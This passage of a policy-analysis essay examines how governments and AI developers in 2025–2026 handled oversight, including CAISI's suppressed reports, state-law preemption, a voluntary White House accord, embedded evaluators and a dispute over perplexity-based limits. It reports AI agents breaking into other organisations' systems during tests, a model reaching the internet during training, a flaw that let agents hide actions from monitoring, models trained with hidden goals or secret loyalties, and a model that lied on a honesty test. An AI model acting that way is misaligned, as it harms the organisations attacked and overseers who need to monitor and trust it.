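This repeal was the work of an opposition that had won an election, rather than sabotage. The 2024 Republican platform had promised it, and Trump had the authority to carry it out. He ended the duty openly instead of causing it to fail, so voters saw no failure they could blame on Biden.

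Trump's stated reason was competition with other countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safeguards to win the AI race and plans to write the rules afterwards. He argues that a lead gained this way would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He thinks the idea survives because companies want freedom and politicians want simple stories. But an official can sincerely hold a mistaken belief that also pleases donors, so his argument is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

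### The government's own testing unit

Trump kept another part of Biden's system, the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. It tested models by agreement with developers and had issued guidelines on preventing the misuse of models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

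In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

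In June Trump ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they set up the process, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The same people said White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement.

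The pause has lasted longer than that reason would suggest. The White House finalised its tests of models' hacking ability in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the unit was still not publishing on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

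The unit is still working. In October Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, published a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions on knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried it on about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

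The sabotage models do not explain this case well, because the officials who stopped the reports belonged to the government that would have received credit for them. The most likely explanation is that officials were competing for control of testing. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security considerations to count for more. Some officials complained that Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

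Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some results, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. Security is a weaker reason to delete the news that three companies had agreed to tests. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, publicly defended its evaluator by urging the administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

The new testing framework is also secret, and Democrats were still pressing the White House for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). After a lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project over documents about the framework, but then declined to produce the main ones. The refusal came from Cairncross's office, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents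 might have shown whether the framework was kept secret for security reasons or because of rivalry between departments.

The Democrats demanded information, whereas in Hirsch and Kastellec's model an opposition facing a slightly unpopular incumbent wants voters to learn nothing. Alonso and Câmara's work on differing beliefs suggests why the Democrats did so. Opponents who expect a scheme to perform badly gain when the public sees the results.

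### Attempts to override state laws

With the federal duty gone, most binding rules came from the states. The administration and its allies have tried several ways to override those rules, but as of December 2026 Congress has not enacted any such override.

| Date | Who acted | Means | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Republicans in Congress | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
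| December 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, without a court ruling on state laws |
| 2026 | The Justice Department and xAI | Lawsuits over Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Colorado replaced the law in May, before any ruling |
| March 2026 | The White House | Proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
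| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development | The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Proposed statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

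Opponents of state AI rules have had their clearest success in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law. The original law mainly concerned AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. The new one is based on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

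The case resembles what Gieczewski and Li predict, that a threat can stop a policy before any sabotage takes place. But Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had voiced reservations when he signed the law, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat already under way.

People can favor one national rule without opposing oversight. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He says such conflicts burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

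CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

Someone who objects only to conflicting rules should accept a strict national one, so the terms a group would accept are better evidence of its aims than its complaints about conflicting state laws. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, though a group can stay silent for many reasons. The White House repealed the federal reporting duty before it attacked state duties, so conflicts between state laws cannot be its only objection. Its actions are equally consistent with a general belief that such rules slow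 American companies down and with a wish to please those companies.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft combined its freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The rejection does not by itself show their motive, since an opposition that wanted to deny the government a success would also have rejected the draft.

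The Democrats' stated reason has some support from people with no stake in a Democratic victory. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill the White House opposed, was one of 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast reports that they feared the industry would use the freeze in court against state laws. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

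### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with Trump at the White House, and six of them signed a voluntary agreement with him on AI safety. The agreement uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to stop using "artificial intelligence" and use the new term instead. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

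Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
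- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" but that the companies are committed to them either way, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

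The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the findings. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, might still act against a signer that broke its word, because it can treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

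Trump also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. It had created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

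The accord changes little for signers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators. The Trump administration's position changed more. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review models because of those groups' ideological leanings. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often want to slow AI down for fear of human extinction. These ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, then his chief AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

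Some of this distrust is reasonable. An evaluator who wants AI to slow down may be quicker to see danger, and one who depends on a developer's fees may be slower to see it. Disclosing funding, publishing methods and offering a choice of evaluators with different outlooks would all help. But dismissing the whole field removes the check that evaluators provide without correcting any particular error.

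Broockman and Butler found that officials judged policies partly by the party behind them. If the public judges evaluators the same way, an evaluator associated with one side might persuade few people on the other, even if its tests are good.

Sacks seems consistent in opposing restrictions. In June he warned that an overzealous testing process could hinder innovation, whoever ran it. In July he opposed limits on Chinese models, which he said would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who wanted only to protect the leading American developers would not have taken that position. But he is also a venture capitalist, and other technology companies benefit from cheap Chinese models.

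Critics objected that the companies would be judging themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and other Democrats in Congress urged stronger protections, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, preferred voluntary commitments and blamed China for spreading fears about AI.

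### Whether popularity protects oversight

If Gieczewski and Li are right, opponents should leave a very popular measure alone once it is in force. More than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed strict AI rules. The accord came five weeks before the election. The president, who had called fears of AI doom "a hoax", then endorsed audits in general terms, as a politician might if attacking them had become too unpopular.

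The accord may also have served to keep audits from becoming mandatory, since politicians have less reason to require them if voluntary audits satisfy voters. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reports that, on the day of the accord, Sacks said it brought "a new level of transparency and accountability" and was "not something that requires new legislation from Congress". Sacks's remarks are the closest thing to evidence of intent in this case, but someone who sincerely thought legislation was too slow would say the same.

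The change may also have been a response to events. From July onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These disclosures gave officials who had thought the danger imaginary good reason to reconsider, regardless of the polls.

The treatment of existing rules fits the prediction poorly. Trump created his task force against state laws three months after Gallup found strong public support for AI safety rules. CAISI published nothing in the same autumn that Trump praised independent audits. Popularity may protect only the parts of oversight that voters notice. Most people have probably never heard of CAISI, and an unpublished report gets less news coverage than the repeal of a law.

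Now that the election is over, the administration's next steps will help show how much the vote influenced the accord. If the accord was a campaign gesture, officials will probably neglect it and fill none of the posts Trump described, but if the break-ins changed their minds, they have as much reason to enforce it now as they did in September.

### Who would test a model for loyalty to the government?

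An administration that wants AI to be safe may still avoid certain tests. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman discuss models secretly trained to favour a particular person or group. They expect federal agencies to test for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, because either would threaten the government. But officials have no such motive to test for loyalty to themselves, and every public body that can now evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

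The government also has ways to put pressure on developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and other departments control chip exports and antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues point out that a company hoping for quicker approval could bias its model without being asked, though they do not claim that any company has done so. The Pentagon did put pressure on Anthropic during their dispute, effectively blacklisting the company in February.

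An evaluator's motive affects how much the public can learn from its report. Suppose the public thinks there is a 5% chance that a widely used model secretly favours the president. If an independent evaluator would detect this 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a report that it found nothing should lower the public's estimate to about 1% (0.01 / 0.96). If the evaluator would say it found nothing regardless of the result, the estimate should stay at 5%.

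Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress, in either an existing agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. The team would test the models that the government uses and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. In an earlier experiment, auditors needed a model's weights and training data to find a hidden goal that researchers had planted in it, so the team would need much deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

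If the president's opponents held a majority in Congress, they would be eager to find that a model was loyal to the president and might exaggerate weak evidence. Published methods that other evaluators could repeat would limit this, as would a director whom both parties had to approve.

### Delay in the European Union

Governments can also weaken rules by postponing them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The proposal did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

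The standards were verifiably late, and the Commission was delaying a law it had drafted itself, so electoral sabotage is an unlikely explanation. The case shows how a rule can stall without anyone voting against it, when it depends on a body that lacks the time or staff to finish its work. CAISSI has a small budget and no permanent head, so it is vulnerable in the same way.

Europe also faced pressure from the United States. Abiri writes that at a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European allies against rules that might slow Western AI development. European companies were asking for delay too, so it is hard to tell how much the American warning contributed.

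### What the Democratic majority plans

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They plan, among other things, to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority, much as officials in the administration competed over CAISI.

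Trahan may advance her new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. It would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so states may impose new duties first.

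The new majority will strongly influence CAISI's budget. A party that mainly wanted to embarrass the president could hold hearings on AI accidents and leave the unit as it is. One that wanted testing to work would give the unit more money and require it to publish, even though a Republican administration might get the credit before the 2028 election. A new House caucus on AI safety, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican, plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions. If both parties signed those findings, neither could easily dismiss them as the other's propaganda.

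## How developers have treated audits, evaluations and each other

Officials can stop a public testing unit from publishing its results, but testers usually cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. How developers treat laws, critics, evaluators and competitors is therefore the most direct evidence of whether they would make oversight fail.

### Positions on the laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it would have taken on few new duties. The request would also have spared companies from reporting the same thing twice, which a sincere supporter of oversight might want.

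Both American laws ended up weaker than earlier versions. Legislators took a requirement for independent audits out of SB 53 shortly before the final vote. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts and dropped the ban. Technology companies had lobbied against provisions like these, but it is hard to trace any one change to a particular company. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the New York law after the governor had negotiated the weaker terms. They may have supported moderate rules, or they may have been pleased to get the changes they wanted.

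In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

xAI has also gone to court. Besides suing over Colorado's law, it sued California in December 2025 over a statute that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the summaries would expose trade secrets. Neither statute deals with catastrophic risk. A lawsuit is also a poor tool for sabotage, since the plaintiff has to give its reasons in public and a judge decides.

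A developer can endorse a law and still do as little as possible to comply with it. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its detailed voluntary policy outside it. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Any company's lawyers might advise the same approach, because a detailed promise becomes a legal liability once a statute makes it enforceable.

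The think tank RAND's interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), examines influence that doesn't appear as a position on a bill. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry could capture American regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 named advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control over what information reaches officials. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas critics such as Sacks fear strict rules that protect the leading companies. The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much each one matters. Of these channels, control of information is the one outside evaluators could do most to reduce.

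### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit groups that had criticised it, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders. NBC News counted at least seven. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about the bill. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that publishes Gallagher's article, also received one.

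Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode and The Midas Project both said that Musk was not funding them. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding, but less well for a demand for messages about a state bill or for the subpoena to The Midas Project, which was not involved in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

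Litigants often ask for more documents than they need, so a broad request is weak evidence that a company intends to silence anyone. But whatever the motive, a small group that receives such a request has to find a lawyer, and others may decide that criticising the company is not worth the trouble.

### Missing reports and selective scores

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without any, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission before xAI published a report in August.

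Gallagher describes three later cases in which a company did publish a framework and then read it generously:

- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI's own safety report conceded that the measures in place might not meet the standard. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.
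- Google updated its Deep Think mode the same month, and its score on a reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for the model that Google said it ran on. Google pointed to that older model's safety evaluations, then said it had done more tests. A week later it released a new model, which suggests that users had been using it already.
- xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%.

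The Midas Project is an advocacy group with reason to dislike at least one of these companies, but each case is based on the developer's own documents and statements. The last score is suspicious because it falls just inside the limit, though a developer could also get that score by training its model to lie less until it met the standard.

Developers can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

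Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if no version is better than another. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above their true level on average. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the study, saying any developer could test before release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but a company could select among safety test results in the same way.

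### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to competitors. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

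Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed exceptions to its rules only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and it said it would then press for regulation. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any change, to stay more protective than the other developer, and to make the change only if doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might make its safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed the sentence in September.

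The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a badly protected model, strict safeguards on a second model drive customers away and protect few people. Williams and colleagues object that a company would first have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and developers keep much of that secret. If a company compares itself with five rivals and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each one's safeguards to be weaker, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one false reason to relax its own. Some harms also grow with the number of users. A chatbot that gives bad advice to people contemplating suicide does more harm if more people use it, whatever a competitor's chatbot does.

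The clauses could also weaken standards gradually. If two companies took turns accepting 5% more risk than the other, the risk would double after about 14 steps. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this if the company kept it. Anthropic's clause included no such promise and relied only on the company's own judgment that the extra risk was small. Under either clause, the least careful developer influences the others without obstructing their audits.

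Competition also affects how a company interprets its own test results. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. A strict promise that binds only one company can therefore weaken the evaluations used to apply it.

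Developers sometimes slow down on their own. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after one of them got onto the internet during training. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, without any such incident. These delays are short, but race models in which every company always rushes would not predict them.

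### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Although each company could have chosen tests its rival would fail, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat, though it was more worried about some other OpenAI models.

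The exercise covered only models already on sale, and each company knew that the other would publish too, which discouraged unfair tests. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. Anthropic could withdraw that exception. A developer can prevent a competitor from testing its models by closing the competitor's account, and could cite its terms of service as the reason.

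### Who can redact, delay or veto an outside assessment

Outside evaluators got more access in 2026 than before. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR complained that it had had little time to test them (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, since testers can get early access to a model and still have too little time with it.

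In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk from automating AI research. It published the original review and a version updated for changes Anthropic was making to its report, with a list of the differences between the two.

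In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Anthropic gave that access to the evaluator METR in October. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help criminals or competitors.

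In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of models. The terms of such agreements vary by company and assessor.

| Evaluator and company | What the company controls | What the evaluator may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings | It can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed |
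| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approval before anything is published | Anthropic will consider wider rights after the first review |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redactions to a broad public summary | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redactions of confidential information, and approval of staff contacts | It can explain how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions |
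| Transluce at OpenAI | Choice of what it may see, redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models | It will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is the only evaluator in the table whose developer can veto publication outright. OpenAI can ask for delays. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems first. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's own evaluations are poor, although the same right may cover both.

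Under Apollo's terms, it can publish what OpenAI employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which also say that OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Readers learn more from an assessment when the assessor has the right to disclose redactions. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and assessors find a serious problem at 10% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones. The developer removes every serious finding and redacts 20% of the clean reports to protect trade secrets. If nobody may mention the redactions, all the reports look alike, and the reader's probability that the developer is careful stays at 0.5. If the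 assessor can disclose them, a report without redactions raises that probability to 0.69, and a redacted one lowers it to 0.29.

Developers can weaken the second signal by redacting often. If the company in the example redacted 80% of its clean reports, a disclosed redaction would lower the belief only to 0.47. Rules that narrowly limit what a company may remove are therefore worth having even where assessors can disclose redactions.

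OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks, OpenAI must approve each staff member, and Transluce takes no payment. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also complain directly. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

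Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and having the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

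OpenAI had a plausible reason for caution, since outside evaluators can leak secrets to rivals. The summer pilot also had a downside for the company. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and the public learned of it in October. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. It then signed METR up again, which a company trying to obstruct oversight probably would not have done unless it thought refusing would look worse.

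Competition for reputation probably explains some of the access. In Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in the practice. Altman's promise followed Anthropic's in the same way. Rivals can push one another towards more oversight, but they may copy the announcement more closely than its terms.

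### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that developers should slow down together, but they disagree about what to measure. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it 0.8 would have 1.25. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, and lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

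In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, conceding that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ and said shared standards would protect cautious developers from losing ground.

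Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing the data, released Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections to a limit based on loss.

His main point is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from IT之家, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

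| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three Claude models with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, though it could otherwise be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a change to the training data might be harder to tell from a legitimate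 choice.

Finally, Kaplan expects developers under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. His evidence, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), comes from Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. Flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. He would also measure finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He favours embedded auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

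These facts fit a struggle for advantage quite well. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.6. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.8 per token would stop only the second. A simple version of OpenAI's proposal would therefore bind Anthropic sooner, and Anthropic would have a reason to object even if the measure were sound.

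OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want a slower race. Infobae notes that OpenAI's revenue had reportedly stalled at about $50 billion a year, and that its proposal included no figure, deadline or referee. Anthropic's preferred measures include embedded auditors, which it had already accepted on more generous terms than OpenAI had, so a rule requiring them would have burdened Anthropic less.

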